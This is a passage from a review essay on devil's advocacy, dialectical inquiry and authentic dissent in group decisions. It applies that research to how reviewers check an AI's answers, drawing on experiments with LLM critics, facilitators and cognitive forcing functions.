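Mason tried out dialectical inquiry in a company for *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*. Simko (1992) describes the trial in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*. Two groups of senior executives held nearly opposite views of how the business worked, and they had to decide before anyone could test either side's assumptions. Mason presented both cases to them himself. He showed that every item of ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives then wrote a new plan that took account of the contradictions.

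*Assumptional Analysis* turned the idea into a systematic procedure for uncovering, analysing and challenging the assumptions behind a policy. *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* used Bayesian probability theory to formalise the principle that people understand an issue only by hearing the strongest possible debate about it.

Chanin and colleagues point out that the early field studies could prove little. The studies had no control groups, reported no statistics, and relied on the opinions of the participants or the researchers to measure success. Mason's executives might have made a better plan after any well-run meeting. They also disagreed with each other before Mason arrived, so his debate gave structure to authentic dissent and didn't have to create opposition.

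Simko describes a laboratory experiment by the management researcher Richard Cosier, with Ruble and Aplin (1978), in which 108 business undergraduates ran a simulated shop with two products. In each of eight rounds, the students decided on price, product mix, advertising and promotion in three markets whose workings the researchers kept hidden. After the second round, some students received a plan and a counter-plan, some a plan and a critique of it, some an expert's plan alone, and some no advice. The students with the critique made more profit than those with the counter-plan or the unchallenged plan in all three markets, but they made more than the students with no advice in only two.

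Cosier and Aplin (1980) then mailed a case to 32 planners from United Way of America, a charity network. Judges generally rated the reports from planners in the dialectical condition below the others. Reports from the devil's advocacy condition showed a more appropriate degree of risk, while the judges found the dialectical ones far too cautious, according to Simko. Reading two opposed plans alone, with no way to resolve them, could plausibly make a planner that cautious.

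The advantage did not appear in every study. Cosier's *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980) found no overall difference between the techniques across three decision contexts, although context seemed to matter when people used dialectical inquiry. Cosier's *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning* (1981) suggested that planners might get the benefit of examining their assumptions without specifying an alternative plan.

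Mason's side replied that these experiments left out debate, the most important part of the method. Cosier's participants read a plan and a counter-plan, but nobody debated them. Simko quotes Mason's collaborator Ian Mitroff, who saw dialectical inquiry as a way for people with a stake in the problem to discover new options through heated argument, rather than to pick the best option from a fixed list.

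Chanin and colleagues tested a version that included the debate. They put 94 business students into 24 teams, each running a firm in a computerised business game for three simulated years. The firms competed in three industries of eight firms each. In dialectical teams, members wrote conflicting individual plans, then debated and combined them. Two other methods avoided open conflict. In the *nominal group technique*, members wrote down ideas alone, then discussed them and voted. In *Delphi*, they submitted plans separately and got back a summary, without meeting to discuss them.

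| Method (six teams each) | Teams in the top half of their industry | Average rank out of 8 | Average return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical inquiry | 6 | 2.2 | 16.1% |
| Devil's advocacy | 3 | 4.3 | 13.8% |
| Nominal group technique | 2 | 4.7 | 13.6% |
| Delphi | 1 | 6.8 | 9.4% |

Dialectical inquiry won by a large margin on a task with an objective score. But each method had only six teams, and one firm's success in the game depended partly on its rivals doing worse. Chanin and Shapiro had also helped develop the dialectical method they were testing. Their version differed from devil's advocacy in more than the debate, because each member started by writing a separate plan, which may have helped by producing more ideas.

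Fifty years after Mason's paper, Fjermestad counted 52 studies of these techniques and found the same split, with case and field studies supporting dialectical inquiry and experiments favouring devil's advocacy. Part of the reason seems to be whether people take part in the argument or only receive its results. Some experiments presented the conflict entirely through prepared material. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, it was a written document or a videotape.

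Mason's supporters fairly complain that such experiments didn't test their method. But the passive versions may be more relevant to the review of AI answers, because a manager who reads the AI's "yes" and then a prepared case for "no" is in much the same position as Cosier's students. If dialectical inquiry needs a live debate between people who know the business, a written counter-case won't provide one.

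### Predictions with a right answer

Some of the experiments in this dispute used a task with correct answers, which strategic plans don't have. In *multiple-cue probability learning*, people predict a number from several pieces of information, called cues. Schwenk and Cosier (1980) gave a version of this task to 96 undergraduates in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*. Simko reports that the students predicted a company's price/earnings ratio (its share price divided by its earnings per share) from three cues, which measured its ability to pay short-term bills, how fast it sold its inventory, and its debt relative to its equity.

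A simple way to write such a task is

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3+\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the number to predict, the $x$'s are the cues, the $w$'s are the weights they deserve, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The experimenter can choose how much of the variation in $y$ the cues explain, so that even someone who knew the correct weights would make some errors. Advice on how to predict $y$ amounts to a claim about the weights. That claim can be right or wrong, and the experimenter knows which. The person making the prediction doesn't, and has to decide how far to trust the expert, much as a reviewer has to decide about an AI.

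Schwenk and Cosier gave students an expert's plan alone, with a critique, or with a counter-plan. They argued that a counter-plan encourages people to choose one of the two sets of assumptions, while a critique encourages them to examine the expert's assumptions and perhaps form their own from the data. Suppose debt is the most important cue, but the expert's plan is based mainly on the stock cue and the counter-plan mainly on the bills cue. Someone who chooses between the plans will be wrong either way, while someone who has only heard that the expert's evidence is weak may go back to the cues and notice the debt.

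If this explanation is right, devil's advocacy has an advantage on open questions, where both proposed answers can be wrong, but not on the manager's yes-or-no question, where one answer must be right.

Schwenk (1982) gave some students the critique and the counter-plan together. Simko reports that these students, and those given the critique alone, did better than students given the counter-plan alone or the expert's plan alone. This is some evidence that the critique caused the improvement. Chanin and Shapiro objected that dialectical inquiry should already have included a critique, so on their view Schwenk had only rediscovered the original method.

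People may say a challenge helped them even when it didn't make their judgments more accurate. In an experiment on 84 MBA students, Cosier and a colleague gave some students conflicting predictions and others predictions that more or less agreed. According to Simko, the students rated the conflicting advice as more helpful, but their own predictions were no more accurate with it.

Schweiger and Finger (1984) argued that the task used to produce much of the evidence for devil's advocacy may have biased the comparison. Their results suggested that the order in which people received the material could affect how well a technique seemed to work. If people lean towards whatever they read first or last, an experiment with one fixed order can't separate the effect of the counter-plan from the effect of its position.

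Overall accuracy on these tasks also isn't enough to predict how well a technique would work for reviewing AI answers. The same challenge can help when the advice is often wrong and do harm when it is usually right, but Simko gives one overall verdict on the techniques without separating the cases where the expert was right from those where the expert was wrong. An experimenter who makes the expert unreliable will tend to find that challenges help, and that result is weak evidence of how challenging a very accurate AI would turn out.

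### When groups argue and when they agree

From the mid-1980s, David Schweiger and colleagues ran experiments in which groups carried out the techniques themselves. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), groups of MBA students discussed a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, and management academics judged their recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Simko reports that both conflict techniques produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and that dialectical inquiry brought assumptions to the surface better than devil's advocacy did. The counter-plan therefore did seem to help groups surface assumptions, which is the task Mason designed it for.

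Members of the consensus groups reported more satisfaction, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning, because MBA students who will never have to carry out a decision are an imperfect stand-in for managers. The managers used the methods more than once. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy again made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Members of the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups said they had re-examined their own assumptions more, and they were less willing to accept their group's decision. This time the researchers found no differences between the two techniques.

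Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, examined why the conflict groups did better by comparing each group's work with its members' individual work. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups did not. This fits the idea that groups settle too early. Ordinary discussion seems to have added little to what the average member could do, perhaps because people with something useful to say didn't say it or didn't press it.

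The results are consistent, but all of them rest on judges' ratings. Defending its assumptions against an opponent gives a group practice in explaining them, so its recommendation may be more persuasive as well as better, and judges can't entirely separate the two. The game that Chanin and colleagues used avoids this problem. In that game, devil's advocacy did not clearly outperform the nominal group technique, which involves no assigned conflict.

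Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the earlier studies to determine which technique was better, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them. According to Simko's summary, neither technique was superior to the other as a way of introducing conflict into strategic decisions. Pooling such different experiments may hide real differences, because a counter-plan could do well in live debate and badly on paper, and the two results would partly cancel out.

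Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research showed both techniques improve group performance compared with relying on an unchallenged expert. In their own experiment, groups worked on a case either face to face or through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups with dialectical inquiry or an expert alone. This fits Schwenk and Cosier's idea that a critique leaves people free to look for a third answer, while a counter-plan keeps their attention on two.

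Working through computers also led groups to consider more alternatives, and their members were more satisfied with the process than people who met in person. But these groups needed more rounds of voting to agree, and their members were no more satisfied with the outcome.

Evidence from real organisations is much thinner. A 2004 US law requires analysts at intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed a large sample of research on such techniques and found moderate to strong evidence in favour of devil's advocacy. Yet about one in three of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at one agency said they never used any of the techniques. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the research on devil's advocates mixed and notes that the benefits seem to depend heavily on context and that researchers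 have done less work on the method outside the laboratory.

### Better decisions that people like less

One reason for giving the critic a formal role was to get the benefits of disagreement without the bad feeling. The experiments provide stronger evidence that the role brings those benefits than that it prevents bad feeling.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, studied teams that could find the best option only by combining the different clues each member held. Researchers call this a *hidden profile*. Teams often miss the best option because members talk about what they all know and leave out what only one of them knows. In the hotel, one manager might know that the supplier missed its last two deliveries, while another knows that the April guests have paid deposits.

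Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely. They also had more *affective conflict*, meaning personal friction and dislike rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues warn that a team might pick the best solution and then have trouble carrying it out. They recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong habits of constructive criticism, though these are presumably the teams that need it least. They also think the improvement may be smaller when the clues are harder to piece together.

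*Resolving the Paradox of Conflict, Strategic Decision Making, and Organizational Performance* (Amason and Schweiger, 1994) treats this as a general problem. An organisation needs good decisions and people willing to act on them, but the conflict that improves the decisions can make people less willing to act.

Lower acceptance of a decision matters more when carrying it out requires many people's cooperation. A plan to open a hotel needs the support of all its managers, so it may fail if half of them resent it, however good it is. A reviewer who rejects an AI's answer often doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. Lower acceptance may also be reasonable, because people who have just heard the best objections to a decision know more about its weaknesses than people who never heard any.

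The friction may also depend on how the group runs the argument. Simko designed *dialectical exchange*, a more structured form of dialectical inquiry, to control confrontation, and tested it in a business game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers. It performed about as well as ordinary dialectical inquiry, and both beat consensus, but groups using it perceived significantly less conflict. Practice also seems to help. In the study of middle managers, as people gained experience, they reacted more favorably to all three methods and made better decisions in less time.

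In the business game, devil's advocacy drew less favorable comments than the dialectical method. When Chanin and colleagues asked the students for the best and worst features of the method they had used, dialectical teams made 1.6 positive comments for every negative one, and devil's advocacy teams made 1.1. A critic who offers no alternative may be harder to tolerate than an opponent who has also had to defend a plan.

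Simko doubts that managers in a real company would attack each other's plans as freely as students do. If senior executives seem to like a proposal, people will probably argue against it with less enthusiasm, because pointless opposition could damage their standing. A critic with a formal role has permission to object, but still has a reason to object gently when the plan's author is their boss.

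## The case that only real disagreement works

Even a critic who argues hard may fail if the group knows the criticism was assigned. Sunstein and Hastie, in *Creating contrarian teams*, argue that group members discount arguments they think are insincere. They also think an assigned critic has little reason to argue hard. The critic's job is done once the objections are out, even if the group refutes every one of them, whereas a sincere dissenter wants to change the decision.

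The devil's advocate role might even do harm. A group that has answered the advocate may feel it has tested its plan, when its members have only practised defending it. The hotel's managers could leave the meeting more confident of an April opening than when they arrived.

Some of this discounting is reasonable. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, so the odds that a given answer is wrong are 1 to 9. A colleague who reads the emails and forms their own view would object to 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. By Bayes' theorem, an objection from this colleague multiplies the odds by

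$$\frac{P(\text{objects}\mid\text{answer wrong})}{P(\text{objects}\mid\text{answer right})}=\frac{0.60}{0.15}=4.$$

If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer who objects only out of real disagreement is four times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, an objection raises that chance to about 31%. A devil's advocate objects to every answer, so its objecting is no evidence that the answer is wrong. Only the content of its objections can help, and the manager has to judge that alone.

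Charlan Nemeth makes the stronger claim that authentic dissent improves the thinking of the people who hear it even when the dissenter is wrong. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributes this effect to the dissenter's belief, not to the information in the arguments. If Nemeth is right, a devil's advocate won't have the same effect as a sincere dissenter even when making all the same arguments.

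### The same arguments from two kinds of critic

Nemeth describes a first test of this claim in Spirituality & Health. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. All the participants favoured a low sum, below $150,000. The messages they received from the other members were scripted. Two members agreed with the participant. The third either also agreed, argued for a high sum as their own opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

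Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something they had read, and whether the thoughts favoured the participant's position or considered both sides. People who had faced the authentic dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and they gave balanced attention to the two sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their initial position.

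Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, call this defensive thinking *cognitive bolstering*. In the first experiment, participants hadn't known what the devil's advocate really believed, so the researchers tried three versions of the role. One advocate's real opinion was unknown, another was known to disagree with the assigned arguments, and a third was known to agree with them. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted critic, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who faced any of the devil's advocates. What participants knew about the advocate's real opinion made no difference.

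The simplest version of the theory, that listeners discount a devil's advocate because they doubt the advocate's sincerity, doesn't easily explain that last result. It predicts that an advocate whom everyone knows to be sincere will do as well as a dissenter. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone they know is playing a role, because they can't persuade that person to change position, and that playing the role takes no courage. If this is right, assigning the role makes even a sincere advocate less effective, so a manager who knows that a colleague doubts the AI's answer should ask for the colleague's opinion rather than appoint them devil's advocate.

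The researchers isolated the effect of the label by giving both kinds of critic the same script. The gap could be wider outside the laboratory, where a devil's advocate may also argue less hard. But both experiments measured what people came up with, not whether they reached a right answer. Having more solutions helps someone with an open management problem, but is less obviously useful to someone who has to say whether a contract exists. The finding about defensive thoughts also compares a devil's advocate with an authentic dissenter, while a manager who has no dissenter to call on needs to know how a devil's advocate compares with no critic at all.

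### How disagreement changes what a group looks for

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied how groups search for further information before a decision, a task closer to checking. They put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had already chosen the same option individually, while in others one member had chosen differently from the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate.

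Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did, and its effect on confidence was an important reason. Plausibly, people feel sure of a choice when everyone else has made it too, and so see little need for contrary evidence. A real dissenter breaks that agreement, but a devil's advocate doesn't, because everyone knows the advocate made the same choice. A manager who agrees with an AI gets similar confidence from that agreement, and a colleague assigned to object doesn't remove it.

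A less one-sided search is valuable only if it leads to better decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers created a "hidden profile" by splitting up the information so that each member saw mostly good points for the three weaker candidates and an even mix for the best one. In trial runs, 87% of people who saw everything picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of people who saw only one member's share.

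| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Comparison groups whose members all saw everything | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong at first, although the rise in the success rate from 7% to 26% only just reached statistical significance. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information, against 54%. They also focused less on facts that everyone already knew or that suited the speaker. As a result, they said more about the best candidate, which explained their greater success. One group that agreed compared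 preferences, found they were the same, and chose without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

An influential 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from disagreement. Groups meant to disagree solved the problem 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by handing out different information, and got the intended pattern of opinions in at most 15 of 57 groups. In the 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked people for their opinions first and built the groups from the answers.

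Two features of the pilot task limit what a reviewer of AI answers can learn from it. First, every group that agreed had chosen a wrong candidate, so the results give an idea of $g$, the share of errors that a challenge corrects, but not of $l$, the share of right answers it loses. Second, the gain came from pooling facts that different people held. The manager and a dissenting colleague would both be reading the same two emails, so they would have less to pool.

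### When nobody disagrees

Relying on authentic dissent requires someone who actually disagrees. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation can pick people who disagree only if it is forming a group for one decision and knows the candidates' opinions in advance. A standing board can't change its members for every item on the agenda. Real dissent also makes discussions longer and can damage a group's cohesion, and it achieves nothing if the dissenter keeps quiet. The researchers conclude that such groups need substitutes for real dissent.

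Reviewers of a good AI system need a substitute for real disagreement even more. If the AI is right 99% of the time, competent people who sincerely disagree with its answers should be rare, and many of them will be mistaken.

An organisation can sometimes bring in a dissenter from outside. After abolishing the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, the Catholic Church invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce public critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. It listened to him and decided that his argument was irrelevant. But nobody can do this for hundreds of AI answers a day, so organisations often have to choose between using a critic assigned to disagree and having no critic at all.

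The evidence for assigned critics is more favourable when they are compared with having no critic at all. Waddell and colleagues' teams solved hidden profiles better with a devil's advocate than without one, and in the experiments that Schwenk pooled, some form of assigned conflict generally worked better than an unchallenged expert. Sunstein and Hastie cite the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy gave his brother the role and it seems to have broken up a premature consensus. That is a single anecdote, however, and they still call the research mixed.

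Contrived and real dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to keep or increase their investment in a losing course of action. They formed groups of three whose members had either agreed or disagreed beforehand about how to divide money between two options, and gave some groups of each kind a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, the tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gives people who already disagree an excuse to say so, in which case it would help least in unanimous groups, where it is most needed.

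Sunstein and Hastie prefer *red teams*, groups whose job is to defeat a plan or build the strongest case against it. They think that even artificial dissent can help substantially if more than one person is assigned to it, because several critics make the opposing case look more credible. They also recommend giving the team clear incentives to find mistakes, which would discourage critics from making only a token effort.

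Nemeth allows an exception too. Staff at Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, decide to buy a stock, then spend several days writing pages on why that decision is wrong and have to answer questions about what they wrote. Nemeth tells Schlitz that this is about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter. This exercise is a laborious form of consider-the-opposite, and nobody has to disagree with the purchase at the outset. If it works, effort can replace much of what sincerity provides, and the claim that *only* real disagreement works is too strong. Nemeth offers the firm as an example, though, not as a test of whether the exercise works.

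### A language model as the dissenter

A language model can object to any number of decisions and has no career to protect. But its objections look contrived by Nemeth's standard, because it objects only because it was told to and risks nothing by doing so.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested such a critic on 12 groups of four people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. In one of the two discussions, a system built on GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority's view, phrased as a sympathetic question, after about every eight messages.

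On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 with the AI critic, and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. Mental workload rose slightly, from 3.93 to 4.12, as did *psychological safety* (here, how free people felt to disagree), but neither change was statistically significant.

These groups reacted quite differently from the management groups in which human critics left people less willing to accept a decision. People may find it easier to take criticism from software than from a colleague. But the tasks had no right answer, so higher satisfaction doesn't show that anyone chose better. A group that wrongly believed it had dealt with the objections would be satisfied too.

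*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 groups with the same structure. Each group had one discussion without AI and one with the AI critic. In half the groups, the junior could also send the critic private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel. The table shows the juniors' averages, with ratings out of seven.

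| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI critic | AI critic that also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was meant to protect the juniors, but it made them feel less safe and more marginalised. They also reported more mental effort and time pressure. They typed more, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The seniors' ratings barely changed. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

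The later paper seems to include the groups from the 2025 experiment, so its results for the AI critic without the relay probably aren't an independent replication. The juniors' psychological safety with the critic has the same mean and standard deviation in both papers, and their ratings of the outcome match too. Only 12 juniors worked with each version of the AI.

The relay reverses the usual problem with a devil's advocate. The junior really held the opinion, but the seniors thought it came from a machine. One senior told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Some juniors had expected the AI to get their views more recognition and felt intimidated when it didn't. The experiment can't separate the effect of the AI label from the effects of delay and rewording, because no group received the junior's views as an anonymous note from a person.

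*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) gives a further reason to expect such discounting. People in the study were less likely to adopt expressions they believed were AI-generated. They were also more likely to adopt expressions close to the group's norm, and the pressure to conform grew as AI agents made up more of the group. A single AI critic may therefore be easy to ignore, but several could sway a group through this pressure without persuading anyone.

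*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI challenger on a task with a right answer. In 138 groups of three strangers, members chatted by text about which of three candidates to hire for a faculty job. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, a system using GPT-5 followed the chat and sent a message when it judged that one would help. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by presenting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It sent messages either to the whole group or privately to individual members, and it had no access to the candidates' ratings. Chiang and colleagues had earlier tested an AI devil's advocate on groups taking advice from another AI.

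Without the system, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (57%) did, whether the messages were public or private. Members of all the groups reported similar workloads and rated their group's discussion similarly. People who had the public version liked it more than people who had the private version liked theirs.

This is a large improvement for no measurable extra effort, but the devil's advocate may have caused little of it. Nearly everyone also received a summary, and the researchers didn't test the three kinds of message separately. They also counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the system were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from persuading a last holdout to join a majority that was already right, whereas a devil's advocate is supposed to challenge the majority.

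An earlier and larger experiment found no such gain. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 281 groups that had to choose a city for a sporting event. Groups shared more information when they had a facilitator, but neither a human facilitator nor GPT-4o significantly improved their decisions. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their system did better because it addressed several obstacles at once, including early agreement. They also used a newer model and a task in which the members didn't all start out favouring the same wrong candidate. So, as in the experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, the contrived objections went to groups that already had some real disagreement.

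Whether a model's objection is contrived depends mainly on whether the model would have objected anyway. The critic in Lee and colleagues' experiment objected on a schedule, regardless of how well the group reasoned. The system Córdova and colleagues built objected to quick agreement, which may be a warning sign, but it hadn't seen the evidence about the candidates. A model that examines the evidence and is free to agree is more like the colleague who reads the emails. If it objects to wrong answers four times as often as to right ones, its objection should raise the odds of an error fourfold, whether or not a machine can be sincere. People may still ignore the objection because it comes from a machine.

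## Does asking reviewers to question an AI's answer make them more accurate?

An organisation with no one to assign as a critic can still make the reviewer think harder by using a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts people during a decision so that they can't simply go with their first impression. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to explicitly rule out an alternative.

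Ruling out an alternative is similar to consider-the-opposite. Most of the steps researchers have tried with people who receive AI advice are less similar to it.

| What the reviewer does | In the hotel case | Is it consider-the-opposite? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before seeing the AI's answer | The manager reads the emails and decides, then sees the AI's "yes". | No. The manager has no answer to object to yet. |
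| Waits | The AI's "yes" appears after 30 seconds. | No. The manager can think about anything, or nothing. |
| Writes a justification | The manager writes a sentence on why they accept or reject the "yes". | Only if they reject it. A manager who accepts it will mostly write reasons in its favour. |
| Checks assumptions | The manager works out that the AI took the delivery date to be a detail. | Partly. This shows where an error might be, but the manager needn't ask whether the assumption is false. |
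| Asks what would happen if the answer were wrong | The manager realises that the hotel could open without chairs. | No. This concerns the cost of an error, not reasons to think there is one. |

In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, writing a reason against an answer improved people's calibration, but writing a reason for it had almost no effect.

### The 2021 experiment on forcing functions

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general view of how competent an AI is rather than weighing each explanation it gives, and that they may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If so, better explanations won't help much until something makes people read them.

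In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. One group worked without AI. Two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations straight away, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low. The other three groups each had a forcing function. The first saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. The second made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. The third waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

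None of these steps asked participants to consider why the AI might be wrong, though later papers sometimes describe the experiment as if one did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), for example, write twice that Buçinca and colleagues required this. A reader who relied on that description would wrongly take the experiment as evidence for consider-the-opposite.

The forcing groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than the groups that saw its explanations right away. They still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

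The experiment doesn't show which step reduced over-reliance. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that Buçinca and colleagues report the on-demand group's results combined with those of the other forcing groups, so the experiment is weak evidence for waiting in particular. If waiting does help, it may be because someone who looks at a picture of a meal for 30 seconds can choose an ingredient in that time, and so informally answers first. Over-reliance could also have fallen because people became less willing to accept the AI's answers in general, not because they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

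### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer can't be anchored on it, so having reviewers answer first is an obvious remedy. Participants did this in nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Many researchers have therefore used the remedy on all their participants while studying something else.

Kokje and colleagues tested it with a real AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants saw two photographs and decided whether they showed the same man. The researchers told participants the AI could be wrong, but not how often.

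In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's prediction immediately on half of the pairs and could ask for it on the other half. They asked only 27% of the time, and their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two halves. When they had to ask, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement wasn't significant. People seemed to ask when they were unsure and then follow the prediction, whether it was right or wrong.

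In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's prediction, but saw its score for how similar the two faces were only if they asked. They asked on 12% of the pairs where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, so their doubts were somewhat informative. But acting on those doubts didn't help, because after asking, people agreed with the AI less and made more mistakes on the pairs where it was right.

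In the last experiment, 86 participants each judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's prediction shown from the start, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the prediction only if it conflicted with their answer. They could then keep their answer or switch. The table converts the paper's breakdown of decisions into participants' error rates when the prediction was right and when it was wrong.

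| | Prediction shown at once | Own answer first, prediction shown only on conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer went against a right prediction | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final answer matched a wrong prediction | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Answering first made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what a challenge is supposed to do. With an AI this accurate, the break-even condition requires $g$ to exceed 12.3 times $l$. Here $g$ was about −9 points and $l$ about −1.7, so the condition was met (−9 > −21). The rule therefore improved accuracy by 0.9 points, because the right answers it saved outweighed the additional errors people missed. That overall difference wasn't statistically significant, but the separate differences on right and wrong predictions were. Each person saw only three wrong predictions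 under each arrangement, so the 28% and 38% figures are rough.

Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. For this experiment, that conclusion depends on counting only the pairs where people saw the AI's prediction. Under the conflict rule, those people had already chosen a different answer, so they were bound to agree with the AI less than people who hadn't. The count also leaves out the 26% of wrong predictions where the person made the same mistake as the AI. The rule did not flag any of those mistakes. For example, a hotel manager who had already decided that there was a contract would get no sign that the AI's answer was worth checking.

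The cases where people's first answers conflicted with the AI's are more useful. These made up about 15% of pairs, and the AI was right in only 64% of them. People switched to the AI's answer in 59% of the conflicts where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. At 64% accuracy, a challenge improves accuracy if $g$ exceeds 1.8 times $l$, which is a far easier condition to meet than 12.3 times. Asking reviewers to answer first could therefore help identify the cases worth a closer look.

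However, when people disagree with an AI, it might help more to ask them for reasons against their *own* answer than for more reasons against the AI's. When those reviewers' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer 41% of the time. They also felt no more confident when they correctly switched to the AI's answer than when they made mistakes.

### Writing a reason for each decision

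*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones cited a made-up theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results, or proposed the wrong structure. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also wrote a brief reason for each decision.

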